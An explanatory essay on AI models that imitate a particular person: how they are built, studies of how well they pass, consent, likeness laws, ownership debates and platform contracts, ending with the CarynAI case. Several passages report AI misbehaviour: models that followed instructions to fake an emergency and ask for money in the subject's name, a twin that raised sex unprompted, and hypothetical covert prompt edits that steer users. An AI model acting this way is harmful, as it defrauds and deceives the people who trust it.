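# Who should hold and govern AI models that imitate a particular person

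## What is an AI model of a particular person, and what is there to hold?

An AI twin is an artificial-intelligence system built to answer, write, speak or decide as one identifiable person would. Current examples mostly run on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers use a person's letters, messages, interviews or questionnaire answers to make the program imitate that person. In *Who owns my AI twin?*, Jurcys, Greenwald and colleagues (2026) generously describe the result as a digital replica of someone's knowledge, psychological traits, memories, beliefs, preferences, values and behaviours. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a study of twins made from socio-economic survey data, sets a more modest aim, which is to answer new questions as the person would. It calls every twin a "lossy representation" because no set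 of inputs captures a whole person. Other common names are digital twin, digital replica, digital duplicate and clone. The word "twin" implies a closer likeness than any system has yet achieved. In *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026) note that "digital twin" comes from industrial engineering and doubt that it suits a model of a human being.

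A twin's subject is the person it imitates. Its custodian is whoever stores it and can run, copy, change or delete it, usually a company. Its users are the people who talk to it or rely on it, many of whom have never met the subject. Third parties are people whose messages to the subject were used to make the twin, and who may not know it exists. The choice of custodian matters because the custodian's interests can differ from everyone else's.

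A general assistant that remembers its user is not a model of that user. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "personalized" agents, which are tools fitted to a user, from "personal" agents, which replicate the user's voice, reasoning and identity in conversation. An assistant that has stored your dietary preferences uses them to serve you, whereas a twin speaks to other people as you. The difference can be small, however. In August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT search a Mac user's Apple Messages, summarise group chats, and draft and send replies, as Sataua (2026) reported in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts*. ChatGPT with this plugin is still an assistant, but researchers build twins from exactly this kind of archive, and an instruction to reply as the user would brings it much closer to a twin.

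### Three ways to make one

The cheapest method is prompting. The developer writes instructions for the base model (the general model underneath, usually another company's property) to speak as the subject, and adds material about the subject to the same text. *InterviewSim* (Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts ranging from a bare name to a thousand of the subject's past interview answers. Prompting doesn't change the base model. Deleting the prompt removes the twin, but anyone who kept a copy can start it again.

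A lifetime of correspondence may not fit in a prompt. A retrieval store gets around this limit. Software splits the subject's documents into short passages and converts each one into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar matters get similar numbers. When a user asks a question, the software converts the question in the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers and adds them to the prompt. The base model then uses those passages to answer.

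Fine-tuning does alter how the base model behaves. The usual technique, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the base model's own weights (the numbers that training sets) frozen and learns a small correction to them. For a grid of weights W, the corrected grid is

W′ = W + (α/r)·BA

where B and A are two thin grids whose product has the same shape as W, r is the width of the thin side, and α sets the strength of the correction. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns it contains about 16.8 million numbers; with r = 8, B and A together contain 65,536. Training changes only B and A, and the file that stores them is the adapter. To run the twin, the operator loads the base model and the adapter together.

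In *Small Is Enough*, Chakravorty (2026) made such adapters from one academic's papers without any document leaving the user's machine. Three helper models paraphrased 487 of the academic's paragraphs into machine-sounding prose, and each adapter learned to turn the paraphrases back into the originals. Chakravorty set aside 73 of the paragraphs for testing. The adapters removed signs of machine editing better than they restored the academic's style. A classifier gave the output only a 0.51 to 0.53 chance of being the academic's own.

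These methods capture different things about a person. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built several twins of one volunteer from ten years of private messages and asked seven of the volunteer's friends to rank the twins' replies alongside the real ones. Adapters helped most with everyday chat, where brevity and habitual phrasing make a person recognizable. Retrieval helped most with questions about opinions and preferences. Twins that combined the two did best, but the friends still picked the volunteer's real replies more often than any twin's. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with public figures. Training a separate adapter for each person reproduced their personality more closely than putting a hundred interview answers in the prompt, but the share of answers that contradicted known facts rose from 13.8% to 16.6%. They conclude that fine-tuning captures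 how someone communicates but not what they know. Their results complicate this slightly, because the adapters also answered more multiple-choice questions of fact correctly (79.0% against 75.4%).

A twin can also have a voice model, which turns its text into speech that sounds like the subject, and a face model, which turns the text into video. Neither is limited to what the subject can do. The technology investor Reid Hoffman speaks one language, but his avatar speaks 74, according to *The Copy and the Guru* (2026), a blog essay critical of the trend.

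### The parts, and who has them

An AI twin of a person is not a single object that someone can store. Joan Pritchard, an invented example, is retired after teaching chemistry for thirty years. Her old school pays a start-up to build a twin of her that pupils can question in the evenings. Joan hands over lesson notes, letters and some recordings.

| Part | What it is | Who has it in Joan's case |
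|---|---|---|
| Source data | The notes, letters, messages and recordings | Joan has the originals; the start-up has a copy |
| Retrieval store | The searchable version of that material | The start-up, on rented servers |
| Adapter | The learned correction to the base model | The start-up |
| Voice model | The component that produces her voice | A speech company working for the start-up |
| Instructions | The standing prompt: whom to imitate, what to avoid | The start-up writes it and the school approves it |
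| Conversation logs | What pupils asked and what the twin answered | The start-up and the school |
| Access keys | The credentials for running or altering the twin | Two of the start-up's engineers and a school administrator |
| Base model | The general model underneath | An AI company that has never heard of Joan |

Joan can wipe her laptop without the pupils noticing any change. If she persuades the start-up to delete the adapter but it keeps the retrieval store, it can have a rougher imitation of Joan running the same afternoon by prompting any capable base model. If the AI company withdraws its model, the adapter stops working, because it fits only the model on which the start-up trained it. The logs did not exist when Joan signed anything. They record what teenagers type late in the evening, and they are also useful for training the next version of the model.

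It helps to distinguish four verbs that people often use interchangeably: own, hold, operate and govern. To own a part of the twin is to have a legal claim to it. Joan probably owns the copyright in her letters, but the school that employed her may own the lesson notes. To hold a part is to have a working copy and the practical ability to change or delete it. To operate the twin is to run it from day to day, keep it online and pay the bills. To govern it is to decide who may use it, for what, and who can stop it. The start-up holds and operates Joan's twin, the school does most of the governing through its contract, and Joan owns some of the parts.

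Not everyone agrees that ownership is the right claim to make. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) calls it "the wrong frame" and focuses instead on who may inspect, correct, configure, export, suspend, revoke or retire the twin. Separating these powers is useful in practice because a contract can give each one to a different party. For example, Joan might have the right to suspend her twin at any time but not to export the adapter.

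### The Personal Imitation Game

How much is at stake depends partly on how good the imitation is. Wellyanto and colleagues at the University of Illinois tested this in a 2026 study by adapting Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge exchanges written messages with two hidden players and has to say which is which. In their version, the participants all know each other. The judge chats for up to ten minutes with a target and an impersonator trying to pass as the target, then names the real one. To stop the judge from just asking about things like last year's birthday present, the three discuss a set problem, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper.

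Ten groups of three people first played the game without a machine. Judges identified the real target in 17 of 30 rounds, about what chance would produce. People therefore recognise their friends poorly from ten minutes of text about an elephant, which matters when interpreting the machine's scores.

The twin imitated the paper's lead author. He gathered 434,085 messages from six platforms, written between 2013 and 2024, took a 120-item personality test, described his own writing habits and spent an hour on a 2,400-word autobiography. The system used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro without fine-tuning. For each reply, it retrieved the 50 most relevant chunks of the message archive and put them in the prompt, along with the chat so far, the test, the description of his writing habits and the autobiography. The prompt was about 31,000 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), including about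 25,000 tokens of old messages, and each call cost 3.9 cents. The software waited before answering and then typed at 40 words a minute.

Twenty friends and colleagues of the lead author served as judges and rival impersonators. They had known him for six and a half years on average, and nobody told them that an AI was playing. In ten rounds, the twin took the author's place against a friend who was impersonating him, and the judge chose the twin in seven. In twenty rounds, the twin played against the author himself, and the judge chose the author in thirteen. Both results are consistent with guessing, since a fair coin would produce a split at least as lopsided as 7 out of 10 about a third of the time, and one at least as lopsided as 13 out of 20 about a quarter of the time. The study therefore does not establish that the twin beats a friend or loses to the author.

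Other features of the design could have skewed the scores in either direction. Answering two chats at once in the head-to-head rounds handicapped the author. The judges had already read the twin's output earlier in the session, which may have helped them. No version of the twin ran without the archive, so we don't know how much the ten years of messages contributed. The base model was already obsolete. The judges' comments afterwards are perhaps more informative than the scores. Only six of the twenty said they had suspected an AI, even when asked directly. Those who noticed something odd complained of too many emojis, of "Yo bruh" three times in the same format, and of a friend who failed to push back when someone called him incompetent.

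In an earlier and larger test, *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) built twins of twelve people and had 114 acquaintances chat with the twins for three minutes at a time. The best twin, an adapter with a layered memory of past events, passed as the real person in 44.44% of conversations. The best prompted model passed in 25.00%, and the real people were judged real in only 70.53%. Most of the gain over the prompted model came from the adapter, which reached 42.11% without the memory.

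### Other people's messages, and clones nobody authorised

The lead author of the Illinois study wrote only 38.9% of the messages in his archive. The other 265,000 or so came from up to 2,949 friends, relatives, colleagues and dating matches, none of whom had explicitly consented. A twin that works by retrieval pastes their words directly into the prompt whenever they seem relevant. An adapter uses them less directly. Shi and colleagues trained theirs to produce the subject's reply, with the correspondent's messages as context, and used only conversations with partners who had agreed.

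Wellyanto and colleagues took precautions. The raw messages never left the author's device, and he removed names and sensitive conversations before sending anything to Google's servers. A moderator watched every game, and the team destroyed the processed archive at the end. They concede that removing names limits what a twin can usefully recall. A commercial custodian's twin would have the same limitation, and the custodian has less reason to accept it.

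The Apple Messages plugin raised the same problem among ordinary users. The person who installs it gives permission, but their correspondents are not asked or told. Paul Walsh, a security specialist who spoke to Sataua, compared it to spyware. Dave Richardson of the security firm Lookout thought that word "a little too strong", since the user has to switch the feature on, but agreed that the risk is significant. OpenAI says the plugin reads messages only when a request calls for them, builds no index, and leaves the content on the Mac unless the user stores the conversation in the cloud. These measures limit what OpenAI receives, but the correspondent still has no notice and no way to refuse. Wellyanto and colleagues propose putting the controls in the messaging platform, which could notify the other party, honour a refusal for a single conversation and revoke access later. They admit that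 no such scheme can collect consent for a ten-year-old archive whose contributors have lost touch or died.

Because twins are easy to build, people can also build them of others without asking. The Illinois system needed no training or special hardware, but it did need an autobiography and a personality test, which only a willing subject would supply. The study does not show how well a twin would do without them. Shi and colleagues come closer to testing what a hostile builder could do. Their twin, built with 500 training examples and a memory drawn from the same messages, matched the best prompted model, and they put the computing cost at under five dollars. Every model they tested also followed instructions to invent an emergency and ask for money in the subject's name. Wellyanto and colleagues suggest a takedown procedure modelled on the one in American copyright law, so that people could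 file claims of "identity infringement". This would cover clones on public platforms but not one on a private laptop.

### What this likeness means for a custodian

All of this evidence comes from AI twins, though they were text-only, built by researchers, and often of a single person. People who know the subject catch the imitation more often than people who do not, and most users of a deployed twin will not know the subject. When Guo and colleagues repeated their test with five strangers who had read only a short profile of the volunteer, the strangers preferred one of the twins to the volunteer's real replies. If the start-up edits Joan's instructions so that she recommends a particular tutoring service, a fifteen-year-old who was never in her class cannot compare the answer with what Joan used to say. Her former colleagues might notice the change, but they are not the ones using the twin.

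Sounding like someone is also different from predicting what they think. Interview-based twins of 1,000 people did well on a standard social survey in 2024, but *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports much weaker results from 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. Each twin had its subject's answers to more than 500 questions, yet across the outcomes the twins' responses correlated with their subjects' at only 0.20 on average. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the full twins scored 0.748, a version given only demographic facts scored 0.746, and the same base model with no information about the person scored 0.734. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant. A custodian who reports what Joan's twin "thinks" about a question she never discussed is therefore mostly passing on the opinion that the base model would attribute to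 any retired woman with her education, income and politics, in a voice that her pupils take for hers.

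## Does the person imitated own the model, and would ownership be enough?

If Joan Pritchard dislikes what her twin tells the pupils, she would have trouble establishing that she owns it. In Europe and California she has rights over data about her, and in a few places over the use of her face and voice. None of these rights gives her ownership of the program or determines whose server it runs on. *A Private Law Framework for Personal AI Replicas* (Jurcys, Kozuka and Fenwick, 2026) describes the existing law as partial and fragmented. Intellectual property, data protection, personality rights, contract and liability each cover part of the problem.

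The data rights are the broadest. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the British version of it and the California Consumer Privacy Act all let people make demands of an organisation that processes their data. Joan could ask the start-up what data it holds about her and have it correct mistakes, and in some circumstances have it erase the data or hand it over. These are claims against a particular organisation, and they come with exceptions, but an owner can exclude everyone else from using what they own and can also sell it. *Who owns my AI twin?*, by Jurcys and co-authors, points out that people who design a character in an online game usually lack these powers, because the platform owns the character and gives them only a licence to use it in the game.

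### Laws about likeness

Tennessee has gone furthest towards treating a person's likeness as property. Its ELVIS Act of 2024 gives people a property right in the use of their name, photograph, voice or likeness in any medium. Chi Onwurah, in *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, a briefing for a bill in the UK Parliament, says that people can freely assign or license the right and that it passes to their heirs. But the right covers only the use of the likeness, so a company licensed to use Joan's voice can keep the file that produces it.

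The NO FAKES Act would extend this idea to the whole United States by creating a federal intellectual property right in a person's voice and likeness. Online platforms would have to remove AI deepfakes that the person portrayed had not licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The committee advanced the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026 (McDermott, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, 2026). Its Republican sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, tried to get it through the Senate on 30 September, but fellow Republican Ted Cruz alone blocked it (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026). If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again.

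Denmark's government introduced its own bill on 8 October 2026, sixteen months after a broad political agreement. Zenia Stampe, the culture minister, wants to ban sharing realistic digital imitations of someone's appearance or voice without consent, and to make platforms remove them quickly. Performers would also get protection against imitations of their performances. Stampe hoped the law could take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reported that the bill would still allow satire, parody and political or social criticism unless they amount to seriously dangerous misinformation. Stampe conceded that the courts would find this line hard to draw. Onwurah's briefing, written before 9 September, lists Denmark as a country that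 has already given citizens full ownership of their likeness, but the bill had not yet been introduced, and a ban on sharing gives people much less than ownership.

Onwurah's own bill deals most directly with AI twins. She planned to present it on 9 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbench MP ten minutes to argue for a new law. Such bills seldom pass without government support. Hers would ban creating a digital twin of a person without that person's explicit consent, the standard that UK data law applies to sensitive information such as health records. Children under 13 could not consent. The bill would include exemptions, possibly for educational research and for people who have died.

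The bill's provisional definition covers replicas that simulate "human appearance and/or cognitive performance", with features such as knowledge, personality and values. This clearly includes a text-only Joan. Onwurah also intends the definition to cover the behavioural profiles that platforms build from likes, purchases and viewing habits to target advertising, a practice she calls "stealth twinning". The wording may not cover these profiles. A table of probabilities that someone will click on a shoe advertisement doesn't converse or imitate anyone, so a court could reasonably doubt that it simulates cognition.

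Joan's twin answers pupils in text, so the Danish bill would not cover it unless the school also gave it her voice. Tennessee's right covers her name, which the school does use. But Joan agreed to these uses when she handed over her letters, and a rule about consent gives little further protection once the subject has agreed. As described here, none of the four measures settles whether the start-up should keep the adapter afterwards, or for how long.

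### The ghost and the shell

*Who owns my AI twin?* (Jurcys and co-authors, *Computer Law & Security Review*, June 2026) argues that the subject should own the twin outright. Paul Jurcys co-founded Prifina, a San Francisco personal-data technology company, according to the author note in *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract* (Fenwick and Jurcys, 2025). The legal change the 2026 paper recommends would create demand for the kind of product such a company makes. That is a reason to read the argument closely, but it should be judged on its reasoning.

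The central metaphor comes from the Japanese anime *Ghost in the Shell*. The ghost is the subject's personal data. The shell is everything that houses and runs it, from the servers to the software. Jurcys and co-authors complain that the law has elaborate rules for the shell and treats the ghost as an afterthought. Their case for reversing this runs roughly as follows:

1. Western property law recognises a thing as someone's property when it has clear boundaries, that person controls it exclusively, and it has value for them.
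2. Data that a person keeps in a personal data enclave meets these conditions, so the person can own it.
3. The data is what makes a twin the twin of this person. The shell is replaceable.
4. The person who owns the data should therefore own the twin.

A personal data enclave is a store, online or on the subject's own device, that only the subject can open. Joan would fill hers by using her access rights to get copies of the data that Google, Facebook, her doctor and her fitness tracker have on her, and by adding her letters. The enclave's boundary defines what she owns, and her password gives her exclusive control over it. As evidence that the data has value, Jurcys and co-authors cite research on what people think their data is worth and the widespread fear of leaks. An important limit on their claim is that Joan would own only the data inside the enclave, not copies held anywhere else.

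The step from owning the data to owning the twin depends on how much the data (the ghost) matters relative to the software around it (the shell). They estimate that a game character is about 90% shell and 10% ghost, because the player only picks from settings that the games company supplies. But they think most of a twin's value comes from the ghost, because an empty data vault is worth nothing and the software will change many times while the data continues to identify one person.

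### What other legal scholars object to

Most legal scholars in Europe and the United States have rejected ownership of data, as Jurcys and co-authors acknowledge. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition argued in 2016 that no legal principle by itself justifies exclusive rights over data, so anyone who wants such a right has to justify it. Two lawyers, Gärtner and Brimsted, wrote in 2017 that "the courts have yet to discover" data ownership. Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence, who proposed data trusts in 2019, doubted that ownership would give people the control they hope for.

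Jurcys and co-authors reply that these critics were discussing data in the abstract, as any information at all, because large platforms then held nearly all of it. An enclave changes this, they argue, by putting a clear boundary around the data. They also hold that lobbying by big technology companies helped steer European lawmakers away from ownership, and that the rights people received instead have left the platforms as the owners in practice. They answer Delacroix and Lawrence that a person must own data before placing it in a trust.

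The reply about edges answers the complaint that nobody can say what the owned thing is. It doesn't meet the Max Planck Institute's demand for a reason to make it property, since plenty of things have clear edges and make poor property. Jurcys and co-authors offer an economic reason. Someone who owns the whole of a resource gains from improving it and loses by spoiling it, and so has a motive to look after it. They connect this to the Coase theorem, which holds that resources will be used efficiently no matter who owns them at first, if property rights are clear and bargaining costs are negligible. The theorem therefore gives no reason to make Joan the twin's first owner. A start-up that owned the whole twin would have the same motive to look after it. Neither owner would bear the loss when a pupil acted on the twin's bad advice, unless some other law made them.

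Jurcys and co-authors also cite Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog for the view that current privacy rights give people too little control. But in that 2024 paper, whose title includes the phrase "the futility of privacy as control", Solove and Hartzog go further than Jurcys and co-authors need. They doubt that individuals can protect themselves by managing their own data at all. Ownership would give Joan a stronger right, but it would also give her more to manage.

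### From letters to an adapter

Even if Joan owns the data in her enclave, owning the model is a further step. The argument for it is that her data is the "necessary and decisive" ingredient. But the base model is also necessary, and Jurcys and co-authors themselves call the ghost and the shell inseparable. Their remark about the empty vault is true of a storage vault, but a base model is worth a great deal without anyone's letters in it. In the survey tests by Peng and colleagues, the base model did almost as well without any information about the person as with it, so on that measure almost everything came from the base model. How much the personal data contributes depends on what the twin is for, and Joan's letters presumably count for much more when it has to sound like her.

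Jurcys and co-authors trace their conditions for property back to Roman law, which also had a rule about things one person makes from another's materials. Under Justinian's *Institutes*, issued in 533, someone who pressed another person's grapes owned the wine, because nobody could turn it back into grapes. A cup made from another person's silver belonged to the owner of the silver, because the cup could be melted down again. By that reasoning, Joan has a fair claim to the retrieval store, which still contains her passages word for word. Her claim to the adapter is weaker, because nobody could reliably get her letters back out of it. No modern court has to follow Justinian, but the example suggests that the answer may differ from one part of the twin to another, whereas *Who owns my AI twin?* treats the technical methods as irrelevant because they keep changing.

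### Control on someone else's machine

The argument that people own their AI twins is weakest on exclusive control, and Jurcys and co-authors are candid about why. The maker of a mechanical watch has no further role once you buy it, while the maker of a fitness tracker continues to process your data. An AI twin depends on its company even more, because it works only while the company runs it. Jurcys and co-authors compare this connection to an umbilical cord and accept that ownership is illusory if the company can cut it. They conclude that the person imitated must have guarantees that this will not happen, but they do not explain who would give the guarantees or how that person would enforce them.

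The argument that exclusive control is a ground for recognising ownership is somewhat circular. If the twin is on a company's servers, the subject would gain exclusive control only after the law had recognised their ownership and required the company to respect it. The argument works best when the subject already holds the twin, but that is also when they need it least.

An enclave does not fix the problem, because a twin that uses a remote base model has to send the data out to generate a reply. The Illinois twin kept its raw archive in something like an enclave, but it still sent old messages to Google every time it replied. The AI company behind Joan's twin can also withdraw its base model without taking or changing anything she owns.

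### Two owners of one message

Other people wrote most of this archive, which raises a difficulty that Jurcys and co-authors do not address. If its subject loads all of it into an enclave, then on their account he owns everything inside, including what others wrote to him. They rightly stress that each person's compilation is unique, because nobody else has the same combination of records. But compiling a unique collection does not make someone the owner of every item in it, just as a stamp collector does not own the stamps he stole. His correspondents could also load the same conversations into their own enclaves and, on the same account, own them too.

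The conflict disappears if each person owns only the copy behind their own wall, which is how Jurcys and co-authors mostly put it. Paper letters have long worked similarly, with the recipient owning the sheet and the writer keeping the copyright. But this kind of ownership would not help Joan much, because it would not cover the copy on the start-up's servers or the letters in a former colleague's attic, and whoever has those can build another twin. If ownership instead followed the information wherever it went, Joan could stop the start-up, but any of her correspondents could stop her too. Jurcys and co-authors need the narrow version for their property argument and something closer to the broad one to give subjects the power they promise.

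### Owners can sell

If Joan owned her twin, she could also sign it away. Tennessee's likeness right, for example, is freely assignable. The start-up's lawyers would only have to change a line in the standard terms so that Joan assigned the twin to the company when she ticked the box. She is retired, flattered to be asked and unlikely to hire a solicitor. California's AB 2602 makes some vague clauses of this kind unenforceable in contracts for personal or professional services. European data rights are weaker than property in most respects, but they are harder to sign away, because a company cannot buy a person's right to see what it holds about them.

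Jurcys and co-authors write that a twin is like an arm or a face in the digital world, but this comparison weakens their case for ownership, because most legal systems prohibit selling an arm. If a twin really is that close to the person, the subject needs a right that cannot be given away, which looks more like a personality right than ownership. Fenwick and Jurcys want the subject of a twin to "retain ultimate rights over its use, transfer, or deletion", but this leaves unclear whether someone who has transferred a twin can later take it back.

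Legislators could close this gap by letting subjects license a twin for a fixed term but forbidding them to sign away the power to suspend it. The result would resemble the separate powers that *Cognitive Digital Twins* favors over ownership, and it would protect Joan better than ownership that she could give up by ticking a box.

### Keeping the twin at home

A subject who holds every part of the twin doesn't need to ask a company for control. Fenwick and Jurcys recommend encrypted enclaves and computation on the subject's own device. They also suggest federated learning, in which many devices train on their own data and send only the changes in the weights to a shared model. Federated learning is useful to a company that wants to learn from thousands of people, but Joan doesn't need it because she has only one twin.

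To keep the twin herself, she would download a base model with published weights and free software to run it. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at four bits each, takes up 4 gigabytes, and a decent laptop can run it. One with 70 billion takes up 35 gigabytes and needs a more expensive machine. She would keep the retrieval store and the adapter with the model on an encrypted disk. The model's maker might stop publishing it but could not delete her copy. Chakravorty's adapters show that the training can happen on a subject's own machine, though they captured that academic's style only weakly. They are the only evidence here from an actual twin. The rest of the evidence for and against self-custody comes from experience with other kinds of encrypted file.

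Encryption scrambles the files so that only someone with the key can read them. If Joan forgets her password to a platform, the platform can email her a way back in. Self-custody is meant to keep everyone else out, so nobody can restore her access if she loses the key. In 2013 James Howells, a Welsh computer engineer, threw out a hard drive that held the key to about 8,000 bitcoin, and in January 2025 a High Court judge dismissed his claim to search the landfill for it. Joan's loss would be less final, since she can rebuild her twin if her letters survive somewhere else, but she then has to keep that place safe as well.

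She could split the key among people she trusts. Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. In its simplest form, software treats the key as a number *s*, picks a random number *a*, and calculates

f(x) = s + ax

for x = 1, 2 and 3, using remainders after division by a large prime number. Joan gives one result each to her daughter, her solicitor and an old friend. Two points fix a straight line, so any two of them can work out *s*, while one person alone learns nothing about it. If her friend loses the envelope, no harm follows. But any two of the three can open the twin without asking her, so Joan has in effect appointed a committee.

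Encryption protects the files on a stolen laptop if it is switched off. While the twin is running, though, its files are unencrypted in the laptop's memory, where malicious software can copy them. Unlike Joan, a company can pay someone to watch for intruders. But a thief who breaks into the company may steal thousands of twins instead of just hers.

If Joan's pupils are to question the twin in the evenings, her laptop has to stay on, connected to the internet and open to requests from strangers, which makes it much easier to attack. Most people in her position would rent a server instead, but then a company would again have access to the machine. The software also needs regular updates, and each change of base model requires a new adapter, which Joan must train herself or find someone to train. Her thirty years of teaching chemistry did not teach her how to do this, and anyone she hires will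 need the key.

Self-custody therefore suits a twin that only its subject uses, such as a private drafting aid, much better than one that speaks to the public. Self-custody also protects only the subject. The people whose messages went into the archive have no more say than before, and users have to trust any changes the subject makes. For example, a politician with sole custody of her twin could make it omit one of her past votes.

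### When it is permissible to make one

Ownership and self-custody concern who has power over a twin that already exists. The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm start earlier, with when it is permissible to duplicate a person at all. They proposed a "minimally viable permissibility principle" in 2024. In Fenwick and Jurcys' summary it has five conditions:

- Consent: the subject has authorised the duplicate.
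- Minimal positive value: the duplicate serves some constructive purpose.
- Transparency: people who deal with it know that it is not the real person.
- Harm mitigation: its creators anticipate and prevent foreseeable harms, such as deception or damage to the subject's reputation.
- Contextual integrity: it appears only in suitable settings and does not replace a person whose presence matters.

A duplicate that meets all five conditions is permissible but not necessarily a good idea. Some critics think the list is too short. Miyahara and Shimizu object that it leaves out what happens to the value of a rare talent once people can copy it. Singh and colleagues worry that relying on this kind of technology will weaken people's practical judgment.

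The five conditions also don't specify who should hold the model, though most of them need a holder to carry them out. Someone has to keep the notice on the chat window that tells pupils they are talking to a program, and refuse if the school wants the twin to sit in on a disciplinary meeting. Joan's start-up could meet every condition on the day the twin opens, then quietly add the tutoring service to her standing prompt a month later. People could disagree about whether that breaches the harm condition, and the principle makes nobody responsible for checking.

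Fenwick and Jurcys accept that the principle does not cover data ownership, technical safeguards or enforcement, and they would fill that gap by making the person imitated the owner. Joan could get some of the same protection through the terms of her consent, for example by agreeing to the twin only as long as this start-up holds it and shows her every change to its instructions. She would still rely on the start-up to show her the prompt it actually runs.

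## Whose interests does a platform serve when it holds the model?

A company that hosts AI twins puts every subject in Joan's position. The subject uploads letters or recordings, accepts the terms, and then manages the twin from a settings page. The settings might include which documents the twin draws on, which topics it avoids and who may talk to it. The twin runs on machines the subject never sees, and the company writes the settings page and can add, remove or redefine any setting.

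The marketing suggests more control than this. Delphi (2024), a company that builds twins for paying customers, called its product "a verified entity owned and controlled by the person it represents". Uare.ai's *Welcome to Uare.ai* offers an AI "Owned and controlled by you, always." The contracts vary more than these slogans do, and they determine how much control the subject has.

### What the customer agrees to

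ElevenLabs makes voice models. Under its *Terms of Service (non-EEA)* (2026), dated 9 October, customers keep their rights in the recordings they upload and the speech they generate. They also give the company a free, permanent and irrevocable licence to use both in running and improving its services and developing new ones. ElevenLabs can pass this licence on to others. The licence also covers the customer's voice and "other indicia of your persona", and a similar licence covers the voice model. ElevenLabs promises not to commercialise a voice "on a standalone basis" without permission, but it is unclear whether this covers a product that blends many voices. Customers can ask the company to delete a voice model and can opt out of training at any time, but opting out does not undo earlier uses.

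ElevenLabs' *Terms of Service (EEA)* (2025), for customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, include a similar permanent licence, but it covers only what customers upload and the voice model, not the speech they generate. These customers also get 30 days' notice of most changes to the terms and can cancel without charge, and German customers get at least six weeks' notice. Elsewhere, new terms normally take effect at once, and the only notice may be a new date at the top of the page.

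HeyGen makes video avatars that look and speak like a real person. Under its *Privacy Policy* (2024), the company trains its models on what customers upload unless they object in writing. HeyGen's *Content Moderation Policy* (2024) makes the customer the owner of a custom avatar and requires the explicit consent of the person the avatar shows.

Clone Labs records what customers do on their computers and uses the recordings to predict what they want and act for them. Its *Terms of Service* (2026) rule out training a general-purpose model for other users on private content without separate consent. But the company owns, and may train its models on, any "deidentified" data it derives from that content, meaning data that could not reasonably identify anyone. This standard is hard for a twin to meet. Deleting names leaves a person's habitual phrasing, which is partly how the volunteer's friends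 recognised him in the study by Guo and colleagues.

Uare.ai sells twins through a monthly membership. Its *Subscription & Credits Terms* (2026) set out what members pay and lose, and its *Delete Your Individual AI or Account* explains how they can erase the twin.

| Service | Training on customers' data | Outputs and ownership | When the account ends | Changes to the terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
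| ElevenLabs, outside Europe | Yes, unless the customer opts out; earlier uses stand | Customer keeps the rights, subject to the company's licence | The licence continues; the customer loses unused credits | Usually immediate |
| ElevenLabs, in Europe | The same | Customer keeps the rights; the company's licence covers uploads and the voice model, not outputs | The same | 30 days' notice of most changes; six weeks in Germany |
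| HeyGen | Yes, unless the customer objects | Customer owns the custom avatar | The company aims to act on deletion requests within 72 hours | Policy changes apply on posting |
| Clone | Deidentified data only, unless the customer consents to more | Customer owns the outputs | Stored data may remain; the company keeps deidentified data | On posting, with extra notice of material changes where practicable |
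| Uare.ai | The company promises never to train a public model | The company tells members they own the twin | Members normally lose their credits; they can delete the twin separately | 30 days' notice of material changes to a subscription |

The customer in these contracts is whoever opened the account, who may not be the subject. Suppose that Joan's start-up gets her voice from ElevenLabs, accepting the terms and declaring that it has the right to share her recordings. The February version of ElevenLabs' *Terms of Service (non-EEA)* (2026) gives outsiders no general right to enforce the contract, so Joan could not rely on ElevenLabs' promise about standalone use. If the start-up also commissioned a video avatar from HeyGen, it would own the avatar. The most useful term in these documents for someone in Joan's position is probably HeyGen's, which allows the person depicted to request removal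 of their likeness at any time, whoever the customer is.

The companies also limit what they owe if something goes wrong. ElevenLabs' February terms allow it to change, suspend or end any part of the service without notice or liability. They cap its total liability at $100 or what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, whichever is greater, and Clone has the same cap. A customer who has paid $60 for a voice model can therefore recover at most $100, however much misuse of the voice harms their reputation, unless the law where they live overrides the cap.

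### CarynAI

The press covered CarynAI, an AI twin of a real person, from launch to closure. Caryn Marjorie, a 23-year-old American influencer, had 1.8 million Snapchat followers, mostly men, and could not reply to them all. In May 2023 the company Forever Voices launched a twin of her that fans could talk to on the messaging app Telegram for a dollar a minute. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and the developers trained the voice on more than 2,000 hours of her YouTube videos, according to Digital Trends. Marjorie's business manager showed Fortune (2023) an income statement with $71,610 of revenue from the first week of testing. Marjorie hoped the twin would fill the gap between her and her audience, and thought the company might "cure loneliness".

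The test had 1,000 users, so they paid about $72 each on average. One user, whose posts Centennial World quoted, wrote that customers paid for time in advance and that the length of the twin's replies determined how much of it they used. If so, the $72 bought 72 minutes of replies, some of which customers may not yet have used, and the company earned more when the replies were longer. The average payment therefore wouldn't show that the average user chatted for over an hour, as the same user inferred.

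Within days the twin was talking about sex. Marjorie told Fortune (2023) that this had caught her and the Forever Voices team off guard. Her manager would not share updated accounts but said the previous 48 hours had produced a six-figure payout. Academics writing in The Conversation tried the twin and found that it brought up sex unprompted. Marjorie read some of the chat logs and found many of them "so scary that I wouldn't even want to talk about it".

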